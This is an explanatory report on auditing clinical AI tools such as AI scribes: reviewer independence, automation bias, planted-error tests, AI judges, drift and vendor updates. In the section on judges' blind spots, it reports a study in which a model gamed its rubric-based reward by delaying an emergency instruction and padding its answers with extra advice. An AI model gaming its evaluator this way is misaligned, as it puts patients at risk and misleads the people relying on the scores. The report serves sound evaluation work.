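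Sometimes the vendor supplies the reviewers, as in Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals, where the vendor employs the reviewing physicians. A hospital in this position can still choose the sample itself and have its own clinicians regrade part of it without seeing the vendor's grades.

Reviewers on the hospital's payroll can be just as dependent. If the executive who championed an AI scribe also writes the reviewer's annual appraisal, the reviewer has a reason to call a borderline error minor. Choosing the reviewers or rewording their instructions can have the same effect as suppressing their findings. It is safer for reviewers to answer to the patient safety office and to send their results simultaneously to the executive and whoever can suspend the tool. The executive can then comment on the findings but can't edit them.

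### How the tool's answer influences the reviewer

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, that tested whether doctors trained in AI are still prone to it. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

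Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound recommendations, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the difference on the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from good advice helping the other group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below it.

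An older experiment with mammograms shows how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
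|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures suggest that a hospital shouldn't assign reviews to its most junior staff. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. The figures do not predict what would happen in a clinic, though, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

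Warnings can help a little. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, if all three models overlook an error, the traffic light will be green.

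The better remedy is for reviewers to make their own assessment before they see the tool's output. A radiologist checking image-reading software can record her own reading before the software's mark appears. A reviewer grading an AI scribe's note can listen to the recording first, list what the note has to contain, and then check the draft against that list.

### What the treating clinician's signature is worth

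A clinician's signature on every note, the usual reassurance about AI scribes, is not an independent check. The clinician normally reads the draft before writing anything, and checking it carefully uses up the time the scribe was supposed to save. *From authoring to editing* points out that sign-off works only if clinicians are good at reviewing drafts and actually review them, and that the published evidence doesn't establish either.

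Clinicians vary in how many AI-written notes they correct. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The second group may have better scribes or may check less carefully, and a survey can't show which.

There are still good reasons to rely on the treating clinician's signature. She took part in the consultation, sees every note, and can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. If the example hospital checks 100 drafts a week, the treating clinicians are the only check on the other 1,900. Some serious errors should also be obvious to them. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, and two recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said that an examination was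 impossible, but the note described the rash anyway.

Review can remove most errors when done properly. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, older dictation software tends to produce garbled words, which are probably easier to spot than a fluent but false sentence.

A clinician's signature on a note is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure how often the tool makes errors. A hospital that counts only the errors its clinicians correct misses the ones they overlook. Asking clinicians to grade their own notes, as the University of California, Davis pilot did, has a similar weakness, because a physician who missed an error when signing a note could easily miss it again.

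### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Independent reviewers miss errors too, and a hospital can find out how many by planting some in the drafts they review. Someone outside the review team takes drafts that have passed a thorough check, puts one serious error into each, and mixes them with the ordinary sample. Reviewers should know that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones. The altered copies must stay out of patients' records.

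The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is their sensitivity. Their false-flag rate is the share of sound drafts that they wrongly fail. Together these determine the error rate that the hospital will see:

observed rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

If reviewers catch 70% of faulty drafts and raise no false flags, a true rate of 2% looks like 1.4%. Even a few false flags have a large effect, because there are so many more sound drafts than faulty ones:

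| True rate | Observed, 70% caught, no false flags | Observed, 70% caught, 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

With 1% false flags, a scribe at the acceptable rate of 0.5% would appear well above the warning limit. The hospital can prevent this with little extra work by having a second clinician confirm every flag, since there are only a few each week. Missed errors are harder to correct because nobody knows which drafts contain them. At 70% sensitivity, the sequential test in the previous section would pass a scribe with a true rate of 2% about one time in three, instead of the planned one in ten. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take 213 clean drafts instead of 149. The hospital can allow for missed errors by using the observed rates of 0.35% and 1.4% in the test instead of 0.5% and 2%.

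A hospital needs a reasonable number of planted errors to estimate reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers catch 14 out of 20, their true sensitivity could be from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 35 out of 50, the range is about 56% to 81%. A hospital can reach 50 over a few months by planting three or four a week.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and realistic omissions are hard to make. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note. Only 71 passed checking. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. Anyone who deletes an allergy to create a test error therefore has to search the whole note for other mentions of it.

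### Two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements

In double review, two people grade each draft separately, and a third, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements. Suppose two reviewers grade the same 200 drafts:

| | Reviewer B: fail | Reviewer B: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: fail | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: pass | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 188 of the 200 drafts, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But each of them failed only 5% of the drafts, so they would agree on 90.5% of them even if each had picked the failures at random (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

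κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The value is low here because both reviewers failed only four of the 16 drafts that at least one of them failed. Kappa tends to fall when errors are rare, even if the reviewers are just as good, so the hospital should also look at the full table.

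A low kappa often means that the definition of a serious error is too vague. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, kappa was 0.18. With a written grading guide it was 0.66, but that comparison used different models and details, so the guide may not explain the whole improvement.

Reviewers will still disagree about some outputs. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper written mostly by Google employees, say it is common for two physicians' ratings to diverge by 30% to 40% or more. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, separate disputes that an adjudicator can settle from those where clinicians can reasonably differ. Whether a note includes an emergency instruction is the first kind, and whether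 the note is complete enough is the second. Forcing a verdict on the second kind would hide reasonable disagreement.

Adjudicating the 12 disagreements in the example would take about two hours, at ten minutes each. But the adjudicator never sees the 184 drafts that both reviewers passed, including any with errors they both missed. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so the pair catches 91%. If instead a fifth of errors are of a type neither would ever notice, and each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the rest, each still catches 70% overall, but the pair catches only 79%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that using AI as a second reader for diagnosis improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first reader for the same reasons. A pharmacist and a doctor may therefore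 make a better pair than two doctors from the same clinic.

### Radiology's experience with scoring colleagues

Radiologists have reviewed one another's work for years, often through RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR). A radiologist who reads a new scan often also looks at the patient's earlier scans. According to ACR's *RADPEER*, she can then score the previous radiologist's interpretation on a standard scale, with no extra reading.

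At Lahey Hospital and Medical Center in Massachusetts, 40 radiologists used the peer review system and reported discrepancies in 1% of cases. Jennifer Broder, who oversaw the department's quality, knew this was too low because she kept finding mistakes of her own that nobody had pointed out. In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), she explains that colleagues treated the reviews as a formality and skipped cases with significant errors to avoid submitting a poor score. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) puts the everyday error rate at 3% to 5% of studies. If Lahey's true rate was in that range, its reviewers reported only a fifth to a third of the errors.

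The scores were also unreliable. Health Imaging describes a test in which 21 radiologists scored the same 25 discrepant cases, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.11. Reducing the scale to two categories raised the kappa only to 0.20. The system also rarely identified poor performers, according to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*.

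In April 2017 Lahey switched to peer learning. Radiologists submitted errors and "great calls" anonymously, without scores, and the department did not use the submissions to evaluate anyone. Reported discrepancies rose from 64 in the ten months before the change to 488 in the ten months after. The ACR has since announced a replacement for RADPEER that combines peer review with peer learning.

Peer learning produces more examples of errors but not an error rate, because radiologists choose which cases to submit. A rise from 64 to 488 could therefore reflect more reporting, a broader idea of what to report, or both. A hospital that stops using a tool when its error rate passes a set limit still needs a random sample of cases to estimate that rate.

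Reviewers of a clinical AI tool are mainly judging a product, which should make them more candid than if they were judging a friend. They lose that advantage if they grade signed notes, because an error there also reflects badly on the clinician who signed. The hospital should therefore give reviewers the tool's original drafts, without the clinician's name, and promise not to use the results in anyone's appraisal.

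### What AI judges grade

All of this takes a lot of clinicians' time. One vendor's scribe drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues. Clinicians could never review that many, but an AI judge can. The judge receives the source, such as a transcript, along with the tool's output and a rubric of written criteria, and returns a verdict or score for each criterion. Ordinary software can handle some checks, such as verifying a dose calculation against a fixed rule. A judge is useful for questions that take interpretation, such as whether a note records that a patient stopped a medicine because of side effects.

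The evidence that a judge needs depends on how people use its scores. The scores might only inform clinicians who are already reviewing the same cases. People might also use them to decide which notes clinicians review or which version of a scribe goes live, and a vendor might use them to train the scribe. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that this can happen informally. For example, a team might try five versions of a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

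### Calibrating a judge against clinicians

A hospital can calibrate a judge in four steps, which follow the recommendations of Abou Mrad and colleagues:

1. Several clinicians grade the same outputs separately, using the judge's rubric and without seeing its scores.
2. An adjudicator settles disagreements on questions that have a right answer. For other questions, the hospital keeps the range of the clinicians' answers.
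3. The hospital fixes the judge's model version, instructions and settings, so that it tests the same judge that it will use.
4. It compares the judge with the clinicians on each criterion, against limits for missed errors and false alarms that it set beforehand.

Many healthcare studies that use AI judges rely on few or no human experts for validation. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 such studies, in which 13 had no validation by human experts and the others used a median of three experts.

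The third step matters because a small change in wording can greatly change the results. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer 1,295 suspected errors in scribes' notes. The same model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had at least one confirmed failure, so whoever controls the instruction can largely determine the error rate.

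Clinicians' checks showed that a panel of AI reviewers given the strict instruction raised few false flags but missed real failures. Two clinicians separately checked samples of the panel's decisions. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors it had confirmed, but they also judged all 13 of the suspected errors it had considered important and then rejected to be genuine.

Overall agreement with clinicians can be misleading here too. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example of 100 notes, five of which lack a vital emergency instruction:

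| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes caught | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safe notes wrongly flagged | 0 of 95 | 5 of 95 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 95% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.64 |

Judge A and Judge B each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, even though Judge A is useless and Judge B is good. A real evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care had a similar problem. The judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

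### When the judge and the tool share blind spots

AI judges are worst at detecting omissions, the most common error scribes make. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribe errors in three published audits cited by Fox and colleagues. The team tested judges on 500 pairs of notes, each containing a correct note and a copy with one fact missing, added or altered. A judge that rated the flawed copy lower only as often as chance would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

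The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Neither rewording the question nor taking a vote among several verdicts solved the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help, and human reviewers can use the same method. Even so, the more sensitive of two versions flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the complete notes. Physicians seem to be more even-handed, since they caught omissions about as often as factual errors in a separate study with planted errors.

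With those figures, the example hospital cannot tell from the judge's flags whether its scribe has passed the stop limit. If every serious error is an omission, the formula gives an observed rate of 6.4% when the true rate is 0.5% and 6.8% when it is 2%. False alarms account for nearly all of both figures. The judge is still useful for finding errors. At a true rate of 2%, it would flag about 136 of the week's 2,000 drafts, and about 15 of those (11%) would have a serious omission, compared with 2% of drafts chosen at random. The hospital can therefore use the judge to pick the risk-directed sample and have clinicians grade the random one.

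Choosing versions of a tool by their scores can also make a shared blind spot worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a scribe that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no criterion for follow-up advice, the judge may pass the note. If the team then keeps whichever version of the scribe scores highest, the omission could become more common even as the scores improve.

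In a study of medical consultations, a model learned to exploit its judge. Its training reward added up points for items on a rubric, so the model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. It did this, and its answers became less appropriate on physicians' criteria that were not part of its training. Ontario's scoring of scribes also let points on some items make up for points lost on others.

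Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family than the tool, partly because models tend to favour their own writing. That probably helps, but models from different families make some of the same mistakes. In the evaluation of the children's system, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of several models agreed with physicians no more than the best single judge did.

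The two papers differ most on which outputs clinicians can safely leave unchecked. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that several independent AI checks could clear low-risk outputs automatically and send ambiguous or high-risk ones to clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues object that AI checks cannot refer errors they miss, so clinicians also have to review a random sample of the outputs that passed. The results on omissions support this objection.

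Abou Mrad and colleagues want the final test to exclude any judge that a hospital or vendor used to improve the tool. Clinicians who did not help develop the tool would compare its old and new versions on cases that nobody used during development. They would not know which version wrote each output or how the judge scored it.

### Monitoring the judge as well as the tool

A judge can change after the hospital has calibrated it. Its developer may update the underlying model without changing the product's name, or someone may revise the rubric. If the share of notes that pass then rises, the scribe may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient.

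Two checks help to tell these apart. The hospital can have the judge regrade a fixed set of old notes with known answers, and clinicians can grade a fresh random sample:

| Judge's scores on the fixed set | Clinicians' findings on fresh notes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same error rate as before | The judge has changed |
| Unchanged | More errors, and the judge flags more too | The tool has got worse, or its cases have become harder |
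| Unchanged | More errors, but the judge's flags are steady | The tool is making errors that the judge can't see |
| Changed | More errors | Both may have changed, so the hospital should rely on clinicians until it has recalibrated the judge |

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using a CUSUM chart, like the one for the scribe's errors, to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge. When the chart crosses its limit, the hospital investigates the judge, the rubric and the tool. If the judge has been blocking unsafe notes, the hospital needs another safeguard in place before it switches the judge off.

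Nobody has yet tested these proposed requirements as a whole, and 19 of the 66 references behind them are preprints. The FDA's guidance on planned changes to AI devices sets no accuracy thresholds for AI judges, and in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the agency asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine.

### Outside assurance laboratories

A small hospital may have nobody independent of the manager who bought the tool. It could exchange reviewers with a neighbouring hospital or use an outside laboratory that tests AI tools for many buyers. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of hospitals, technology companies and other organisations, planned a national network of such laboratories. Its leaders and two federal health officials described the idea in JAMA in December 2023.

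The coalition's members include Microsoft, Google and large hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic, which develop AI themselves. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that these organisations could end up judging the products of smaller competitors. The coalition's draft rules from late that year required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers whose tools they tested. Disclosure makes buyers aware of a conflict but does not remove it, and a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to keep vendors happy.

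The plan then lost political support in 2025, when Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary in the Trump administration, publicly distanced the department from the coalition. The coalition had meanwhile begun working with the Joint Commission on guidance for hospitals, a year before the commission launched its voluntary AI certification. Even a laboratory without conflicts of interest could only help a hospital decide which tools to try, and the hospital would still need its own acceptance test.

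Radiology has a different kind of outside assurance, which assesses the practices that use the tools. The American College of Radiology (ACR) awards its ARCH-AI designation to practices that implement AI responsibly, for instance by setting up a governance group with clinical, technical and compliance leaders. The college is using the programme to develop a formal accreditation, which it expects its council to approve in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*. A practice with the designation could still use an inaccurate image-reading tool, though it should be more likely to notice the problem.

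## Finding failures that sampled reviews miss: incident reports, drift and updates

Even careful, independent reviewers can find errors only in the outputs they check. The example hospital checks 100 of its scribe's 2,000 drafts each week, which would be enough to show within a few weeks that serious errors had risen to 2% and stayed there. Some failures are too sudden, too rare or too local for that sample to catch, and others leave no output to check.

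### What a random sample misses

Suppose an update on Monday morning makes the scribe drop the allergies from one note in five. By Friday, when the reviewers grade the week's sample, the scribe has produced about 400 faulty drafts. If clinicians correct half of them, the other 200 are already in patients' records.

A rare error can go unnoticed for much longer. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 notes, reviewers who check one draft in 20 would see it about once every two years.

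A hospital-wide average can obscure a failure at one clinic. If one clinic wrote 40 of the 2,000 notes and a faulty microphone there raised its serious-error rate to 25%, the rate for the whole hospital would rise only from 0.5% to about 1%. The hospital's chart would take about 15 weeks to reach the line for suspension.

A sample of outputs also can't include something the tool never produced. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). A hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is meant only for adults, so it doesn't prioritise the scan of a child with bleeding inside the skull. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes the tool will flag it, and the child's report is several hours late.

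Other signals can cover these gaps:

| Failure | Signal that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Sudden fault | Automatic daily counts of alerts, failed runs and missing inputs |
| Rare, severe error | Incident reports, followed by a search of all outputs for the same error |
| Fault at one site or scanner | The daily counts, split by site, scanner and software version |
| No output | The number of eligible cases compared with the number the tool processed |

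For some AI tools that read images, a hospital can also get a warning about individual scans. Stanford HAI describes a framework that uses a group of other models to estimate the uncertainty in an AI tool's reading of a possible brain bleed. A sudden increase in uncertain readings from one scanner would be a reason to examine that scanner.

These signals don't replace the random sample, because none of them gives an error rate. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues also think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

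### How drift starts, and what reveals it

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time caused by changes in patients, data, clinical practice or the model. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans and found that the positive predictive value (PPV) of a risk score used across the Veterans Health Administration had fallen. Few hospitals could draw on so much data, and Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, said in the article carried by Scientific American that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products.

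| What changes | Example | Indicators | Harmless reason for a change in the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fewer patients have sepsis | Calibration, alert volume | A flu outbreak brings in sicker patients for a month |
| Data feeds | Blood results arrive after the tool has run | Missing or late inputs | The model hardly uses those inputs |
| Clinical practice | A test becomes routine | Calibration, override rate | Staff dismiss repeat alerts for patients they are already treating |
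| The model | The vendor installs a new version | Alert volume, results on reference cases | The new version is more accurate |

Alert volume is the easiest indicator to collect, but it can stay nearly the same when the patient population changes. The sepsis model in the earlier example has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If the share of hospital stays with sepsis falls from 2% to 1%, the model's alerts fall only from 1,140 to 1,070 per 10,000 stays. Its PPV falls from 14% to 7.5%, which means the number of false alerts for each true one rises from about 6 to about 12.

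A calibration check would show the problem. A model is well calibrated if, of every 100 patients for whom it predicts a 10% risk, about ten go on to have the condition. If only five do, the model overestimates the risk, even if it still ranks patients in the right order.

Changes in data feeds are easy to overlook because the tool keeps producing scores from whatever data it receives. If the laboratory renames a blood test, a risk-scoring tool may treat the result as missing. A change can also alter inputs without removing any. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of scans that the AI tool flagged, to nearly half. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, while the AI tool itself was unchanged. In this case the alert volume did reveal the fault, and a new threshold corrected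 it.

Clinical practice can change while the patients and the software stay the same. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only when they suspected sepsis, and the hospital then makes the test routine. A model that had learned to treat the order itself as a warning sign will now overestimate many patients' risk. The override rate (the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss) may then rise. But it could also rise because staff are tired of alerts, or fall because they have started accepting alerts without reading them.

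A change in any of these indicators is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that anyone has come to harm. Even a count of dangerous outputs doesn't prove harm. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites two studies of AI advice in Kenyan primary care. In the first, reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final records. In the second, a later trial with 9,691 patients, there was no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the AI.

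An indicator is also useless if nobody has to respond to it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's approach, in which a monitoring plan specifies when staff will review each measure, who has to act if it changes and what they will do. The paper acknowledges that the cost of this approach is a problem for health systems with fewer resources.

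### Four systems followed after deployment

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compares the performance of four AI systems before and after deployment. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the observation periods, which lasted 18 to 24 months.

It is not entirely clear how far the data are real. The methods section describes restricted patient records from a large Russian healthcare organisation and approval from a hospital ethics committee. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Elsewhere, however, Kopanitsa calls the work a "conceptual and methodological contribution", and a table comparing it with other studies lists its monitoring signals as "explicitly modeled". The likeliest reading is that the records are real and that the odd wording is a warning against generalising from them. But the systems are anonymous and access to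 the data is restricted, so outsiders would find the exact figures hard to check. The overall pattern is more useful than any single number:

| System | AUROC before deployment | First six months | Later | Calibration slope before deployment | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
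| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In the first six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, while their slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen little cause for concern. The system for scans had the largest fall in AUROC and the smallest in slope, so a hospital needs to track both.

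Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, and late data in three. Changes in patient demographics had no clear association with worse calibration. Neither did the override rate in the two systems that recorded it, so a steady override rate is weak evidence that a tool is still well calibrated.

Kopanitsa recommends using missing and late data as early warnings because a hospital can see them at once, whereas the outcomes needed to check a prediction took between one day and eight weeks to arrive. The case for a causal link between missing data and calibration is weaker, because both got worse over time and could be associated even if neither affected the other. Four systems in one organisation are also too few to settle the question.

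### How acting on warnings makes a tool look worse

Outcomes can also mislead once clinicians act on a tool's warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure doesn't fall, and a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

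The effect can be large, as these invented figures show:

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients whose blood pressure falls | 40 | 16 |
| Unflagged patients whose blood pressure falls | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent PPV | 40% | 16% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 62% |

The model performs equally well in both columns, and in the second it has helped staff protect 24 patients. A hospital that applied a stop limit to the apparent figures might switch the model off. If the vendor retrained the model on these outcomes, the new version could rate such patients as low risk and stop warning about them.

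Conversely, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment because of it, the patient's death makes the prediction look right.

A vendor could excuse almost any fall in performance by claiming that treatment prevented the predicted events, so the hospital should record whether flagged patients were treated. If staff treated only ten of the 100 flagged patients, treatment can't account for all 24 expected events that didn't happen.

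Statistical adjustment can also help. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. Clinicians who trust it arrange early follow-up for high-risk patients, which may keep them out of hospital. Methods from causal inference can correct for the effect of the follow-up, in effect by comparing similar patients who did and didn't get it. That becomes difficult if nearly every high-risk patient gets follow-up, or if the records don't show why clinicians chose it. Results from silent mode aren't affected by how clinicians respond to the model, but they become out of date.

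### Updates and the notice a hospital needs

An acceptance test applies only to the version the hospital tested. If the vendor changes the model without telling anyone, the hospital keeps relying on an error rate that may no longer be accurate. Updates are common; Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software version updates.

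Some updates change patients' care. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit of a tool that measures lung nodules, small growths that doctors monitor in case they are cancer. Staff compared the old and new versions' results on the same scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to alter decisions about follow-up. The comparison doesn't show which version was right.

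*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that the companies hosting language models can change them without a new version number. Even a scribe vendor that rents its model from such a company may not know about the change.

A better test score is weak evidence that a vendor's update has improved a tool. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested updates to prediction models on several collections of datasets, accepting every update that raised the score on validation data. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates performed the same or worse on new data. For 12 tasks based on past clinical data, the figure was 20%. Small gains were the least reliable. Of the updates that had raised the score by half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were not real improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that had raised it by more than two points.

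This happens because developers try many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, and that score is partly luck. The models in this study were not commercial products, but a hospital can ask any vendor whether it tested an update on data that it had not used to choose the update.

A contract should require at least three things:

- The vendor gives written notice before it changes the model, its instructions or the software around it. For the example hospital, a month would be reasonable, because a sequential test of about 250 drafts takes two and a half weeks at 100 drafts a week.
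- Every output carries the version number of the tool and of any model it uses.
- The hospital can stay on the old version until the new one has passed.

Vendors may object that supporting several versions is expensive, and a company that hosts a language model may withdraw an old version. If it does, the hospital still needs advance notice so that it can test the new version in time or stop using the tool. Urgent security fixes also need an exception that lets the hospital install them first and test them the same day.

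### Re-running a fixed set of reference cases

Repeating the whole acceptance test after every small change would be impractical. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a compromise in which changes to the model's architecture led to full re-testing but corrections to coding errors did not. This saves work, but the mammography upgrade and the file formats in the Toronto kidney trial altered results without any change to the model. A safer rule is to run a fixed set of reference cases after every change and repeat the full test after major updates or whenever the reference results get worse.

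For a scribe, this takes five steps:

1. The hospital chooses perhaps 200 recordings. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set that covers the main tasks and previous failures. The hospital should add cases from each clinic.
2. It stores the recordings, the correct answers and the old version's drafts where nobody can alter them. The vendor shouldn't have them, because it could tune the scribe to these cases.
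3. It runs the set after any change to the model, the instructions or the documents the tool draws on. For an image reader, new scanner software also counts.
4. Reviewers compare the versions case by case. If the old version failed four cases and the new one fails four different cases, the error rate is still 2%, but four notes that used to be right are now wrong.
5. The hospital accepts the update or returns to the old version, according to a limit it set beforehand.

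The fourth step matters because the total can stay the same while the tool's behaviour changes. *Alteron* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers replaced a language classifier with a compressed version. The results suggested that compression can preserve a model's overall performance while making it more sensitive to changes in the wording of its input.

A generative tool will word its notes differently on each run, so reviewers should look for new errors and ignore differences in wording. Running each case several times also helps, since a serious error may appear in only some runs.

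The correct answers can go out of date as well. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, corrected its answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline and rescored the models. A hospital should give its reference set a version number and compare only results from the same version. A model update is also a reason to re-run the fixed set the hospital keeps for checking an AI judge, since *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that updates changed how models graded essays.

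Reference cases show whether a tool has changed, but not how often it fails on current patients. After an update, the hospital should also check more live drafts than usual and restart its chart at zero.

### What an incident report has to contain

"The AI got the allergy wrong" is enough to correct one patient's record, but not to find the cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a list of details for incident reports, including these:

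| Detail | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Finding other outputs, and other hospitals, with the same fault |
| Clinical setting and intended use | Seeing whether staff used the tool for something it was not designed to do |
| The input and the output | Reproducing the error |
| What the clinician did next | Learning whether the error got past human checking |
| Severity, and the group of patients affected | Deciding how urgent the problem is and who else is at risk |
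| Corrective action and any recurrence | Checking whether the repair worked |

A nurse can't look up most of this during a shift, so the software should attach it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends time-stamped logs of inputs, outputs, system states and errors so investigators can reconstruct what a system did. The VA, by contrast, could not tell afterwards which records staff had written with a chat tool.

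With good logs, a hospital can use a single report to find many errors. If a doctor reports that the scribe confuses two drugs with similar names, the hospital can search every note that mentions either drug. This is one of the few practical ways to find an error that affects one note in 10,000.

### Why AI errors go unreported

Most errors never reach an incident system. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, found that they preferred to report problems with electronic records to colleagues and supervisors rather than through formal channels. It also cites an analysis of 12 years of incident reports from England and Wales, in which health IT failures made up far less than 1% of the total. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes under-reporting among nurses to workload, limited feedback and a culture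 of blame.

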